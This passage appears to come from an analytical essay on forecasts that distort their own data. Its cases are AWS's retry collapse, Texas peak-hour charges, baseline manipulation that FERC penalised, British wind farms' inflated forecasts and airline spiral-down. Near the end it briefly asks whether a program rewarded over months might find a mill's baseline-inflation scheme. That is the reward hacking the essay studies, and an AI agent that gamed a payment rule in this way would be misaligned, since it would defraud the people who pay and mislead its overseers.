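Part of Amazon's outage in Northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025 fits the pattern. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a software defect made the database service DynamoDB unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. The system that manages the physical servers behind EC2, Amazon's server rental service, holds a lease on each server and must check the server's state every few minutes to keep it. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases began to expire.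 Customers' running machines were unaffected, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 a.m., and the manager began to set up leases again. There were so many servers that the leases timed out before the manager could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The manager was making no progress even though the original fault was gone, which AWS describes as "congestive collapse".

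Engineers had no established procedure for this. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work at 4:14 and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28, three hours after DynamoDB recovered, every server had a lease. Both measures fit the earlier example, since limiting work reduces the load and a restart discards the backlog. AWS also plans to limit incoming work by queue length in a separate part of EC2 that distributes network settings.

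AWS does not give the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot calculate the load at which the manager would have recovered without help. The retries that AWS blames came from its own system, not from customers. Customers' records were also misleading, because some attempts to start a machine failed with an "insufficient capacity" error when the physical servers lacked leases. A planner who read those errors as a shortage of servers would have bought more. Customers' autoscalers could not fix the problem, because they add capacity by starting machines.

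### What a forecaster would learn

A forecaster trained on usage under a hard limit would learn that the program needs about as much as the limit allowed. If new limits are set to its forecasts with no margin, the forecasts become self-fulfilling, and revealing the mistake takes other evidence, such as killed processes, slow responses or usage under an occasional higher limit.

A forecaster trained on data from a retry storm would greatly overestimate demand. If the storm in the example happened on a Monday morning, a forecaster that follows weekly cycles might lead the scaler to provision for 1,400 requests the next Monday. With that much capacity, no requests would time out, only 700 would arrive, and the new data would begin to correct the forecast. The mistake costs money, but it shows up in the data, whereas a limit that is too low does not. MongoDB's query forecasts can also overestimate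 demand if they count retries.

The size of the error also depends on whether the operator counts calls or attempts. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) overloaded a language-model server. Calls arrived at 60% of its capacity, except during a 107-second burst at 270%. Without retries, normal service returned within nine minutes of the burst. When clients retried each call up to three times and the server kept working on calls they had abandoned, clients received no answers to calls made in the 12 minutes after the burst. Four attempts per call raise a 60% load to 240%, so a forecaster that counts attempts could overestimate demand fourfold.

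Zhang and Wang also had the server drop abandoned calls, but this did not restore normal service. The server's counter then missed between a third and a half of the work done on prompts, because it counts a prompt only after the answer begins. An autoscaler that relied on this counter might treat a failing server as if it had spare capacity.

Counting each call once, however many times the client sends it, would avoid the inflation. One of the remedies that Zhang and Wang tested already identifies repeats and attaches a retry to the original call if that call is still in progress. When the server also stopped dropping abandoned calls, this remedy restored service and delivered every call from the burst onward, although some answers were late. Operators who cannot match retries to calls can still look for signs of a retry storm. *RetryGuard* (2025) shows that the retry rate climbs steeply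 once the original load passes capacity, so a forecaster should not treat load recorded during periods with a high retry rate as a measure of real demand. Deleting those periods, however, would remove some of the busiest times from the record.

The distortion in these cases is unintended. Clients retry because they still need an answer, Amazon's manager was trying to restore its leases, and Autopilot fits its limits to whatever usage is recorded. But a score can still favour the distortion. In the ten-reading example, the best limit has a penalty of 9 points if the record is complete. Under a hard limit of 4, the task would die whenever it needed 7, so all ten readings would be 4 and the penalty would appear to be zero. Autopilot would not score the limit this way from the complete record, because it tests every limit against the same readings, and the reading of 7 counts against a limit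 of 4. A program that tried one limit at a time and kept whichever scored best could settle on a limit that keeps killing the task. Soft limits remove most of this scoring advantage, because the task can usually exceed its limit and the high reading stays in the record.

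## Texas peak-hour charges: forecasts that move the peak

Unlike the cloud cases, where one company's software makes a forecast and acts on it, the Texas case involves many companies acting on forecasts of the same event. Together they can stop it from happening as forecast. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, divides the cost of high-voltage lines according to how much power each large customer draws when demand across the whole grid is highest. These moments are called coincident peaks, and ERCOT uses four of them, one 15-minute interval in each month from June to September.

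A customer's average use across the four intervals determines its transmission charge for the following year. *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (Collins, 2026), a briefing for ERCOT's board, gives the 2025 rate as $68.55 per kilowatt. At that rate, a factory that drew 10 megawatts in all four intervals would pay $685,500. Switching off during one interval would save it about $171,000.

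ERCOT can identify the peak interval only after the month ends. Customers therefore buy forecasts from electricity retailers and data companies, and cut their use when a peak looks likely. Households have little reason to do this themselves, because they generally pay a transmission charge on every unit of electricity. But ERCOT's rule also applies to city-owned utilities and cooperatives, many of which run programs to reduce their customers' use at the expected peak.

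### A forecast that fails because customers believe it

Suppose a forecaster expects demand to peak at 83,000 MW at 17:00, with the next highest demand, 82,200 MW, at 18:00. The table shows what happens if customers respond with 1,500 MW of flexible demand.

| Customers' response | Demand at 17:00 | Demand at 18:00 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83,000 | 82,200 | 17:00 |
| Cut at 17:00 only | 81,500 | 82,200 | 18:00 |
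| Cut at 18:00 only | 83,000 | 80,700 | 17:00 |
| Cut at both times | 81,500 | 80,700 | 17:00 |
| Move use from 17:00 to 18:00 | 81,500 | 83,700 | 18:00 |

If customers cut only at 17:00, the peak moves to 18:00, and the forecast is wrong because they acted on it. They then pay for the 1,500 MW they drew at 18:00, about $26 million at the 2025 rate, the same as if they had not cut. A forecast of 18:00 would also be wrong, because customers would cut then and leave the peak at 17:00. As with the database that switches between two server sizes, any single forecast becomes wrong once it is acted on.

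The peak moves because the cut is larger than the 800 MW gap between the two intervals. A cut of 500 MW would leave the peak at 17:00. Customers could also split the 1,500 MW, cutting 1,150 MW at 17:00 and 350 MW at 18:00, so that both intervals fall to 81,850 MW. A forecast of a tie would then be correct, but customers acting separately have no easy way to arrive at that split.

In the last row, customers postpone their use instead of giving it up, and the grid's peak is higher than if nobody had responded. An air conditioner that switches off for an hour has to catch up later, while a bitcoin mine doesn't. Collins includes a study by the consultancy Charles River Associates, which found that households in a 2025 sample used more power than expected after a cut ended, most likely because their homes had to cool down again.

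### Why customers cut for hours

Customers can protect themselves by cutting demand at both times. In the example, this lowers the peak by the full 1,500 MW but leaves it at 17:00, so the forecast is wrong only about the peak's level, not its time.

A site can afford long cuts in power use when stopping costs little compared with the charge. *Predicting Coincident Peaks in ERCOT's 4CP Program*, by Grid Status, a company that sells peak forecasts, works through the figures for a bitcoin mine. The four intervals add up to one hour, and avoiding them in 2023 saved about $67,000 per megawatt. ERCOT estimated that mining broke even at a power price of $72 per megawatt-hour. If each lost megawatt-hour costs the mine $72, it could stop unnecessarily for more than 930 hours before the losses exceeded the saving, enough for seven hours a day throughout the four months. A factory that loses $5,000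 for every megawatt-hour it goes without could afford only about 13 hours.

A forecast can therefore be wrong most of the time and still be worth following. Missing one month's peak costs about $17,000 per megawatt. If stopping for an afternoon costs $500 per megawatt, a customer should stop whenever the chance of a peak is above about 3%.

But if everyone follows this rule, demand falls on every day with a warning, and the month's peak is more likely to land on a day without one. If customers cut 3,500 MW on each warned day, an unwarned day can set the peak even if its demand is up to 3,500 MW below what the highest warned day would have reached without the cuts.

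### Batteries, solar power and a Sunday in June

Something like this happened in June 2024. Many customers believed the month's peak had come at 17:00 on Thursday 27 June, when ERCOT's live figures showed the highest demand. Large sites kept cutting their power use over the next few days, but nearly all ran normally on Sunday 30 June because the peak had never fallen on a Sunday before. The official peak was at 17:45 that Sunday.

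Batteries were the immediate cause of the confusion. ERCOT subtracts the power that batteries draw to charge before it ranks the intervals, but its live total includes that power. According to Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes*, batteries were charging at more than 500 MW during the supposed peak on 27 June and at 63 MW on 30 June. With charging subtracted, demand was 230 MW higher on 30 June than on 27 June. The official peak ranked only 33rd in the live data. From 2016 to 2023, each summer month's official peak had ranked in the top three, except for one that ranked fourth.

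Batteries charge at such times partly because plentiful solar power keeps prices low in the late afternoon. Their owners buy power then and sell it in the evening, when solar output falls and prices rise. This charging has grown quickly. In the first two weeks of June 2024, batteries charged at 600 MW or less in 90% of the intervals when they were charging. A year later, the 90% level was 1,600 MW.

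Customers' cuts can also cause batteries to charge. When large sites switch off within minutes, the grid briefly has too much power, and ERCOT may call on batteries to absorb the surplus. This charging replaces some of the lost demand in the live total, but ERCOT excludes it from the official figure. A customer who watches only the live total could therefore think a peak is still under way after other customers' cuts have ended it.

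### From one small customer to many

A small customer can predict the timing of the peak but can't influence it. Dowling and Zhang (2019), in *Mitigation of Coincident Peak Charges via Approximate Dynamic Programming*, worked out when such customers should cut their power use. Their method works backwards from the end of the billing period, comparing the cost of a cut at each moment with the chance that it will be the peak. It also allows for equipment that can't change its power use quickly.

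In slides on the same work, Dowling and Zhang (2020) note that 40% of the Texas customers who face the charge use less than 10 MW, while forecasts of the grid's demand are typically off by 200–500 MW. A 10 MW customer can change which interval is the peak only if the top two are within 10 MW of each other. But if 200 customers of that size follow the same forecast, they can remove 2,000 MW at once, more than enough to move the peak in the example above, even if each customer's own decision makes almost no difference.

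Some customers are large enough to move the peak on their own. Grid Status points out that a handful of Texas bitcoin sites could each have closed the 230 MW gap in June 2024. Suppose a 500 MW site was off on 27 June and running on Sunday 30 June. By cutting its load by 240 MW, to 260 MW, around 17:45 that Sunday, it could have made 27 June the official peak and paid no peak charge for the month. At the 2025 rate, it would have saved about $8.6 million, with about $4.1 million coming from using less power and $4.5 million from moving the peak to a day when the site was already off.

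This second gain comes from changing the outcome. A program that learns by trial and error might find it, but nobody received it that month because the official peak stayed on the Sunday.

When several customers are large, the best time for one to cut its use depends on when the others cut theirs. Dowling and Zhang model this as a game and simulate customers that learn by trial and error. They report that large customers can learn to lower their charges, but the learning isn't guaranteed to converge. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets*, explain why it might not, using two customers who can move their use between two periods. If the rest of the grid's demand differs between the periods by more than the two customers' combined use, they can't move the peak, and both shift to the quieter period. If the difference is smaller, one customer's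 shift can move the peak and give the other a reason to shift back, so there may be no stable outcome. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues expect Texas to move towards the second situation as large flexible customers join the grid.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated ERCOT's peak day of 2023 with 5,000 MW of flexible demand, which customers could move within the day but not reduce. The peak fell by an average of 2.15% when each customer reacted to what the others had just done, and by 5.53% when each reacted to the average of the others' past behaviour. In the worst case under the first rule, when customers had little room to increase their use at other times, the peak rose by 1.08%. The researchers suggest that customers had crowded into the same interval.

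The averaging helps for much the same reason that gradual retraining stabilized the earlier linear example. Zhang and colleagues recommend that grid operators publish smoothed probabilities of a peak. They found that shared forecasts can make customers respond all at once. Forecasts that differed from one another, or that allowed for customers' reactions, lowered the peak more. The simulated customers were identical, so real ones may be less likely to respond together, at least when they buy their forecasts from different companies.

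### How much customers cut

In 2013, Jay Zarnikau and Dan Thal published a study of how large industrial customers in Texas respond to the charge. Dowling and Zhang cite it for an estimate that this response lowers the peak by about 4%, and they note the lack of data on what demand would have been without the charge.

ERCOT's newer figures also include programs run by retailers, city-owned utilities and cooperatives. Collins reports that cuts reached 4,949 MW in the summer of 2024. On 24 days that summer, they averaged 3,509 MW between 16:00 and 17:00, about 4% of the highest peak in 2025. Most of this reduction came from customers and programs responding to the peak charge. The study included only days with cuts of at least 2,500 MW in that hour, so the average is higher than on a typical summer day.

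The four peaks of 2025 were less surprising than that of June 2024, and all of them fell on weekdays.

| Date in 2025 | Time | Demand (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 17:00 | 77,486 |
| 30 July | 17:00 | 81,908 |
| 18 August | 17:00 | 83,968 |
| 4 September | 17:30 | 80,076 |

These figures show how much power customers drew after any cuts, so they don't show how much customers cut. As of April 2026, ERCOT had not released its analysis of all the cuts made in 2025. Its figures for 2024 came out in February 2025, so a comparable total for the summer of 2026 is unlikely before 2027.

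### Demand records that contain the response

If customers cut their demand by 3,500 MW on 18 August 2025, the average for the 24 days in 2024, demand without the cuts would have been about 87,500 MW instead of the recorded 83,968 MW. A model trained on the recorded figure would predict demand after customers have responded to an expected peak. This is useful for predicting the next official peak, but it understates what the grid must supply if the warning fails or customers stop responding. To plan for that case, the operator has to add the cuts back to past demand.

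Meters record only what customers used, so the operator must estimate what they would have used without the cut. Estimates like this, called baselines, also determine what some customers are paid for cutting. The estimate is hard to make here because customers cut on most of the hottest weekday afternoons, which leaves few similar afternoons without a cut for comparison. The missed Sunday in June 2024 happened to provide an afternoon without a cut, but demand on Sundays differs from demand on weekdays.

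Zhang and colleagues have the same problem in their simulation. They acknowledge that the 2023 data already include customers' responses, but assume the effect is small and treat the recorded demand as if nobody had reacted. Actual cuts can reach thousands of megawatts, so their estimates of how far the charge lowers the peak are less certain than the reported precision implies.

Adding cuts back also matters when the rules change. If Texas stops charging by the four summer peaks, customers will have less reason to cut their power use on those afternoons. A forecaster trained only on past summers would then predict cuts that no longer happen.

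### A lower peak at the wrong hour

One purpose of the charge is to lower the peak, so a wrong forecast can be a sign that the charge is working. Grid operators build for the highest demand they expect, and a charge based on the peak encourages customers to reduce it without orders from the operator. In the first row of the table where customers cut their demand, the forecast gets the hour wrong, but the peak still falls by 800 MW. Customers who make the forecast wrong in this way are like the school staff who help a pupil graduate after a model predicted failure.

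ERCOT objects that most of the cuts come at the wrong time. Total demand usually peaks in the late afternoon, when solar farms still produce a lot of power. The grid is under more strain later, when net load (demand minus wind and solar output) is highest and other power stations and batteries must supply the most. On the 24 days in 2024, cuts averaged 3,509 MW in the late afternoon but only 1,331 MW in the hour of highest net load, which was usually between 19:00 and 21:00. The charge also gives customers no reason to cut in winter.

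The study may overstate the difference because it picked days for their large afternoon cuts. But ERCOT found a similar pattern in a small sample of household programs on four days in 2023, chosen for their high net load. On one of those days, the households cut their use by 25% in the late afternoon and by about 3% at the net-load peak.

The charge also shifts costs from customers who cut their use at the peak to those who can't. Much of the money pays for lines that already exist, and customers' cuts don't reduce that bill. If cuts remove 3,500 MW from a peak of about 84,400 MW, the charge on each remaining megawatt has to rise by about 4% to bring in the same amount. A lower peak may save money on future lines, but Zhang and colleagues warn that using the charge to recover money already spent can distort the electricity market.

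### The review under Senate Bill 6

In 2025 the Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 6, which required the state's utility regulator, the Public Utility Commission, to review whether the four-peak method divides costs fairly and to amend its rules by 31 December 2026. Commission staff began the review in August 2025 and sought comments on a draft report in March 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026).

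In July, the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Proposal for Publication of Amendments* (2026) set out a replacement that would use twelve peaks, one in each month, and measure each over 30 minutes instead of 15. Comments were due by 11 August. The commission had published no final rule by early December.

With twelve peaks, each would count for a twelfth of the charge instead of a quarter. At the 2025 rate, missing one would cost about $5,700 per megawatt instead of $17,100, so customers would have less reason to cut demand in hours that are unlikely to be peaks. They would also have a reason to cut demand in winter. But the proposal still uses total demand instead of net load, so summer cuts would probably still come too early in the day.

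The commission also proposes a minimum charge for large customers such as data centres, which could weaken the incentive more. Masum (2026) explains in *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* that a new customer would declare its highest expected demand before connecting, and this would set a floor for its bills for at least 20 years. Once a customer's bill was at the floor, avoiding or moving the peak would not reduce this charge any further. The customer would then also have no reason to cut its demand when the grid needs it, unless another payment or the price of power gave it one.

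Charging customers for their own highest use, whenever it occurs, also keeps the timing of the grid's peak from affecting their bills. *Playing with Peaks* (2025) compares this with coincident-peak charges in a game between customers. Coincident-peak charges lead to a grid peak that is no higher when the rest of the grid's demand is predictable, but higher in several simulations where that demand is uncertain. In its request for comments, the Texas commission asks whether the minimum charge should be lower than proposed, for example by averaging a customer's declared or highest demand with its use at the twelve peaks. Such averaging would restore part of the reward for forecasting the peak.

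## Paper mills and wind farms: payment measured against a forecast

Texas customers move the peak while trying to avoid a charge. Some paper mills in Maine and wind farms in Britain had a more direct reason to influence a forecast, because the forecast helped determine how much they were paid.

When a grid operator pays a factory to use less power, it pays for the difference between the factory's baseline (an estimate of its normal use) and its meter reading. Paying a wind farm to switch off requires a similar estimate of what the farm would have produced. In both cases a higher estimate means a larger payment, and the meter can't show that the estimate was too high because meters record only actual use or output.

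### New England's baseline rule

In June 2005 ISO New England, which runs the region's power grid, started a programme that paid large customers to draw less power between 7:00 and 18:00 on working days. A customer offered a cut for the next day and named its lowest price, which had to be at least $50 per megawatt-hour. If the next day's market price was higher, ISO New England accepted the offer and paid the market price. Electricity users across the region shared the cost.

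The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets in the United States, later investigated several participants, including a mill called Lincoln Paper and Tissue. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the mill explains how the baseline was calculated. For a new customer, it was the average power the customer drew from the grid in each hour of the day over its first five business days. ISO New England then updated the baseline daily, using a weighted average of the previous baseline and the latest readings, but skipped any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer.

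Skipping the days when ISO New England accepts a customer's offer makes sense, because a customer that really cut its use every day would otherwise lower its own baseline until the programme paid it nothing. MongoDB faced the same problem with processor load. But skipping those days also lets a customer keep its first baseline indefinitely, as long as it has an offer accepted every day.

Suppose a mill uses 18 MW, making 8 MW with its own generator and drawing 10 MW from the grid. While ISO New England is setting the baseline, the mill turns off the generator during programme hours and draws all 18 MW from the grid. It then restarts the generator and offers an 8 MW cut every day. The table assumes each new reading has a weight of one tenth in the average.

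| Working day | Power drawn from the grid | Offer | Baseline at the end of the day | Cut the mill is paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 18 MW | None | 18 MW | None |
| 6–65 | 10 MW | Accepted | 18 MW | 8 MW |
| 66 | 10 MW | Rejected | 17.2 MW | None |
| 67 | 10 MW | Accepted | 17.2 MW | 7.2 MW |

The mill's machines use 18 MW throughout, and from day 6 the generator runs as it did before the programme. If grid power costs $60 per megawatt-hour more than the mill's own, the first five days cost the mill $26,400. At a market price of $75, the programme then pays $6,600 a day, so the mill recovers that money in four days.

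Only rejected offers can reduce this income. Each rejection removes a tenth of the remaining inflation, so seven would remove about half. The mill can avoid most rejections by offering at the $50 minimum, since the market price in programme hours was almost always above $50 in 2007.

### Rumford Paper

Rumford Paper's mill in Maine used about 95 MW, and its own generator usually supplied nearly all of it. In 2007 Richard Silkman, who managed the consultancy Competitive Energy Services, proposed a plan much like the one in the example. Rumford later agreed to the facts set out in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). Rumford's senior managers repeatedly asked the consultancy whether the plan was legitimate, and Silkman and his colleagues said it was.

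For five working days from 24 July 2007, Rumford turned the generator down during programme hours. Rumford's draw from the grid jumped to 30–45 MW just before 7:00 each day and dropped to 5–10 MW just after 18:00. The company expected to spend $120,000 on the extra power and to earn this back within a week.

Rumford then ran the generator as usual and offered a cut almost every working day until early February 2008, nearly always at the minimum price. None of the accepted offers led it to reduce its use. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Silkman's consultancy, ISO New England paid $36,193 for the first day. At that rate, Rumford's 85% share would have covered the $120,000 in four days. Payments totalled about $3.34 million, of which Rumford received $2.84 million. The consultancy received 5%, and the rest went to Constellation NewEnergy, which had enrolled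 the mill in the programme.

In January 2008 ISO New England told participants that some of them had learned to profit from inflated baselines, and that it intended to raise the minimum offer. Silkman forwarded the presentation to Rumford's managers and pointed out that offers would then fail on many days, so the baseline would adjust. In February the minimum rose from $50 to $121, and Rumford stopped making offers. ISO New England had not changed the baseline formula. The higher minimum worked because it created more days without an accepted offer, and on those days ordinary meter readings could correct the baseline.

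Operators' records rarely show why an autoscaler acted as it did, but the Rumford documents show why the mill turned down its generator. Doing so raised the mill's costs and made sense only as a way to increase later payments, and the company had estimated in advance how soon it would recover the money. FERC stressed that Rumford turned the generator down in the measured hours "and only those hours".

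### Was there a normal level to depart from?

Lincoln, a smaller mill, turned a generator down by 3 MW while ISO New England set the mill's baseline. This raised the power it drew from about 16 MW to 19 MW and cost about $10,000. ISO New England then paid about $446,000 for cuts that Lincoln didn't make, including $379,000 to the mill itself. On seven days Lincoln missed the deadline or had its offer rejected. Its baseline fell from 19.39 MW to 17.73 MW by February, which removed about half of the inflation.

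Lincoln and Competitive Energy Services did not dispute the main facts, but they denied fraud. They argued that no rule governed how a company ran its generator during the baseline period. They pointed out that ISO New England and Constellation had the meter readings and had raised no objection. After a generator failure at Rumford in November 2007, ISO New England advised the consultancy to restore the July baseline. FERC replied that neither ISO New England nor Constellation knew how Rumford had produced the July baseline. The consultancy claimed to have explained it to Constellation at least three times, but FERC's staff found no credible evidence of this.

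The two sides also disagreed about what counted as normal use. Competitive Energy Services produced a graph of Rumford's trade with the grid, which varied from hour to hour, and challenged anyone to identify the normal level. Lincoln said that its generator was already reducing the mill's draw from the grid by 3 MW, so turning the generator down showed what the mill would draw without it. This is a reasonable description of the generator, but the programme paid for a change in behaviour, and Lincoln made none once it had its baseline. In FERC's view, customers did not have to define normal use themselves, because the formula would measure it if they ran their plants as usual for five days.

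Competitive Energy Services also blamed the programme's design, because a fixed $50 minimum allowed baselines to stay frozen. FERC answered that a weakness in the rules does not excuse exploiting it. Both points help explain how such behaviour arises, since the design made the gain possible and the firms chose to pursue it.

The final payments were mostly far smaller than the penalties that FERC announced.

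| | Programme money received | Penalty in FERC's 2013 orders | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford | $2,836,419 | $10,000,000 | Paid $3,036,419 in total because it was bankrupt |
| Lincoln | $379,016 | $5,000,000 | Bankruptcy court to decide how much of both sums to pay |
| Competitive Energy Services | $166,841 | $7,500,000 | $708,159 penalty and return of the $166,841 |
| Richard Silkman | Not listed separately | $1,250,000 | $600,000 penalty |

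The Bangor Daily News (2016) reported that Lincoln filed for bankruptcy in 2015 after a boiler explosion left it short of cash. In FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), Lincoln accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud, as Rumford had done three years earlier. Silkman and his consultancy did not settle until November 2020, according to FERC's list of enforcement cases. In 2013, their spokesman complained to the Press Herald that they had been given no fair hearing and no chance to cross-examine witnesses. Because every case ended in a settlement, FERC's finding of fraud never went to trial.

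### Baselines that expire

Calculating a customer's baseline from recent days limits this strategy but doesn't end it. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, uses certain days from the previous 45, normally leaving out those with accepted offers, so a customer that inflates its baseline has to keep renewing it.

Linde, which separates air into industrial gases, worked out that seven days of high electricity use at an Indiana site that can use 330 MW would set the baseline for the next 38 days. It would then use less during those 38 days and collect payments. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) adds that from 2020 Linde ran some equipment only to raise its baseline and released the resulting gases into the air. Linde agreed to return $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty, but neither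 admitted nor denied a violation.

Big River Steel, a mill in Arkansas, increased the payments it received without changing its power use. Its load rose and fell in the normal course of business, and MISO paid whenever the mill had an accepted offer and its load was below the baseline. In 2019 the mill began offering a cut of at least 1 MW every day. Once every day had an accepted offer, MISO had no ordinary days from which to calculate the baseline, so its formula used the five highest-load days of all 45. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2023) says that the small offers increased the mill's revenue. The company returned $15.9 million and paid a $6 million penalty, also without admitting or denying a violation. In setting the penalty, FERC's staff considered that a MISO presentation may have suggested that planned shutdowns could qualify for payment.

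The sums involved have since grown. In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient and its affiliates to return about $410 million and pay a $722 million penalty. The commission found that they had collected payments for an energy-efficiency project that did not reduce energy use.

### Do baselines drift upwards?

Enforcement cases show what particular firms did, but not how common it was. Chen and Kleit (2016), in *Money for Nothing?*, looked for signs of inflated baselines among 71 participants in a programme around Philadelphia between January 2010 and August 2011. PJM, the grid operator there, set weekday baselines by taking the five most recent weekdays without an accepted offer and averaging the four with the highest use.

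This formula is biased upwards even if nobody manipulates it. If a customer uses 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 MW on five days, its average use is 10 MW but its baseline is 10.5 MW. A high baseline is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, and a baseline that rises over time is stronger evidence.

Chen and Kleit found that the average baseline rose by 15%, while peak demand in the area rose by only 1–2%. Baselines also rose with experience, and when the researchers compared each participant with itself, an extra 1,000 hours of accepted offers was associated with a baseline about 0.9 MW higher. The average baseline in their data was about 11.8 MW.

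Chen and Kleit also describe a way to gain without wasting power. After four hot days without offers, a customer with air conditioning has a high baseline. If the fifth day is cool, the customer can offer a cut in power use that would happen anyway. Prices tend to be low on cool days, so a customer responding to prices would have little reason to make an offer then. They treat such offers as a sign of manipulation and conclude that the practice grew over time and was widespread among experienced participants.

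This evidence is indirect. Chen and Kleit had no data on power use in hours without accepted offers, so they could not compare baselines with ordinary use. Many small customers left the programme during the first winter, which would have raised the average baseline even if nobody had inflated theirs. Comparing each participant with itself over time avoids that problem, but its use may have grown for other reasons. Experienced customers may also have learned that real cuts are easier on cool days. The study gives good reason to suspect that baselines drift upwards as customers learn the rules, but it can't show how much of the rise was deliberate.

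### Wind farms paid to switch off

On windy days Britain's grid cannot always carry all the power wind farms could produce, so the system operator pays some of them to produce less. According to Energy Voice, the payment is based on each farm's own forecast of how much it will generate.

Suppose a farm declares an output of 126 MW for the next hour but would produce only 100 MW. The meter shows the error if the farm keeps running, but if the operator switches the farm off, the meter reads zero whether or not the forecast was accurate. At £70 per megawatt-hour of forecast output, the farm receives £8,820 instead of £7,000.

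Once the farm is off, nobody can measure what it would have produced. That depended on the wind at each turbine during that hour and on whether every turbine would have worked. The operator can estimate it from wind speeds or the output of nearby farms, but this replaces one forecast with another. Rumford's inflation was easier to detect because the mill's usual use of grid power was on record.

An overstated forecast could even lead the operator to switch off a farm, which would then hide the overstatement. Suppose several farms share a line that can carry 500 MW. They declare a total of 560 MW but would produce only 480 MW. The operator expects an overload and pays one farm to stop. The line stays within its limit, as it would have without the payment, and the operator may believe the payment prevented an overload.

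In 2024 Bloomberg reporters alleged that dozens of British wind farms had overstated their forecasts. They used 30 million records from 2018 to June 2023 to compare daily forecasts with output at times when the farms had not been told to cut production. Utility Week reports that 40 of 121 farms overstated their output by an average of at least 10%, including 27 by at least 20%. City A.M.'s *Ofgem to investigate claims of wind farms overcharging billpayers millions* puts the alleged cost to the public at nearly £51 million since 2018.

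Bloomberg's method makes sense because only a running farm has an output to compare with its forecast, but it assumes that the forecasts were about as inaccurate when the farms were switched off. An average error of 20% over several years is unlikely to be bad luck, but it may not be deliberate. A farm's forecasting model might assume that every turbine is working, for example, and the farm has little reason to correct a mistake that raises its income. One way to test whether the payment drove the error would be to compare forecasts for similarly windy hours when a switch-off was likely and when it was not. If it did, the forecasts should overstate output more in the hours when a switch-off, and so a payment, was likely.

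Two of the farms in Bloomberg's analysis later settled with Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, over the prices they charged to switch off, not over their forecasts. A switch-off payment depends on both the price and the amount of power, and Bloomberg's allegation concerned the amount. Dorenell, which Bloomberg said had overstated its forecasts by around 26%, paid £5.53 million. Ofgem said that some of the assumptions behind the farm's prices had probably led it to recover more than its costs. Dorenell called the breach unintentional and changed its pricing policy. Bloomberg's *UK Wind Farm to Pay £33 Million for Breaching Market Rules* reports that Beatrice, whose forecasts were allegedly 6–10% too high, paid £33.14 million for charging excessive prices.

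Ofgem opened an inquiry into the alleged overstatement and asked the system operator to look into it. It is unclear what the inquiry found or whether it led to a change in the rules on forecasts. Angus MacNeil, who chaired the House of Commons energy committee at the time, complained that there was "no checking mechanism", according to the Aberdeen & Grampian Chamber of Commerce. He suggested using software to predict each farm's output instead of relying on the farm's own figure.

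This would make the forecast harder for a farm to inflate, but the software's training data would have gaps for the times when the farm was switched off. Switch-offs tend to come on the windiest days, when an accurate forecast matters most. Wind measurements would help to fill the gaps. Another way to discourage inflated forecasts is to reward accurate ones while farms are running, although a farm could still overstate its output when it expected to be switched off.

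### From firms to forecasting software

People in companies made these decisions, so the cases are not evidence that a given AI agent would do the same. They do show that a payment rule can reward a distorted forecast and that, in the Rumford and Linde cases, firms changed their operations to collect the reward. The allegations against the wind farms are weaker evidence, because Bloomberg's figures do not show why the forecasts were too high.

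Whether a program would find Rumford's plan depends on what it controls and the period over which it is rewarded. A program that only forecast the mill's power use could not turn down the generator. One that ran the generator to maximise each day's profit would have no reason to turn it down, because the plan lost money on each of the first five days. A program rewarded for profit over several months would have a reason, but to find the plan by trial and error, it would have to keep the generator down for several days and then make offers for long enough to see the gain. A program that could read the payment programme's manual might work out the plan without any trials.

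## Seat and stock limits: forecasts built on sales that capacity cut short

Unlike the paper mills, which profited from a misleading record of their own power use, airlines and shops can lose money because their sales records are misleading. They forecast demand from past sales, but those sales depend on how many seats or goods they chose to offer. A forecast that is too low can therefore lead to low sales that seem to confirm it, just as a hard limit on computer usage can make a low usage forecast look correct.

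### Protecting seats for full-fare passengers

Suppose a flight has a full fare of 400 and a cheap fare of 100. The airline stops selling cheap tickets once a certain number of seats remain, called the protection level. Littlewood's 1972 rule sets this level by comparing the fares. A cheap ticket brings in 100 for certain, while a protected seat brings in 400 only if a full-fare buyer turns up for it, so protecting the seat earns more on average if the chance of that is above 25%. The airline therefore protects enough seats to cover full-fare demand on 75% of flights. For other fares, the share is 1 minus the ratio of the cheap fare to the full fare.

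Littlewood's rule assumes that full-fare demand doesn't depend on how many seats the airline protects for it. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, studied what happens when it does. In their model, some customers would pay the full fare but buy a cheap ticket if they can. The airline treats its full-fare sales as full-fare demand, updates its forecast and applies the rule to the next flight. The spiral-down effect occurs when the airline protects too few seats. These customers then buy cheap tickets, full-fare sales fall, and the airline protects even fewer seats next time.

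*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a student thesis based on the 2006 paper, gives an example with the fares above. The plane has 60 seats, and each flight attracts 50 customers, all flexible. The airline starts by protecting all 60 seats, which is the best choice because everyone then pays the full fare. But it counts only 50 full-fare sales, so it protects 50 seats on the next flight and offers 10 cheap tickets, which flexible customers buy.

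| Flight | Seats protected | Full-fare sales | Cheap sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
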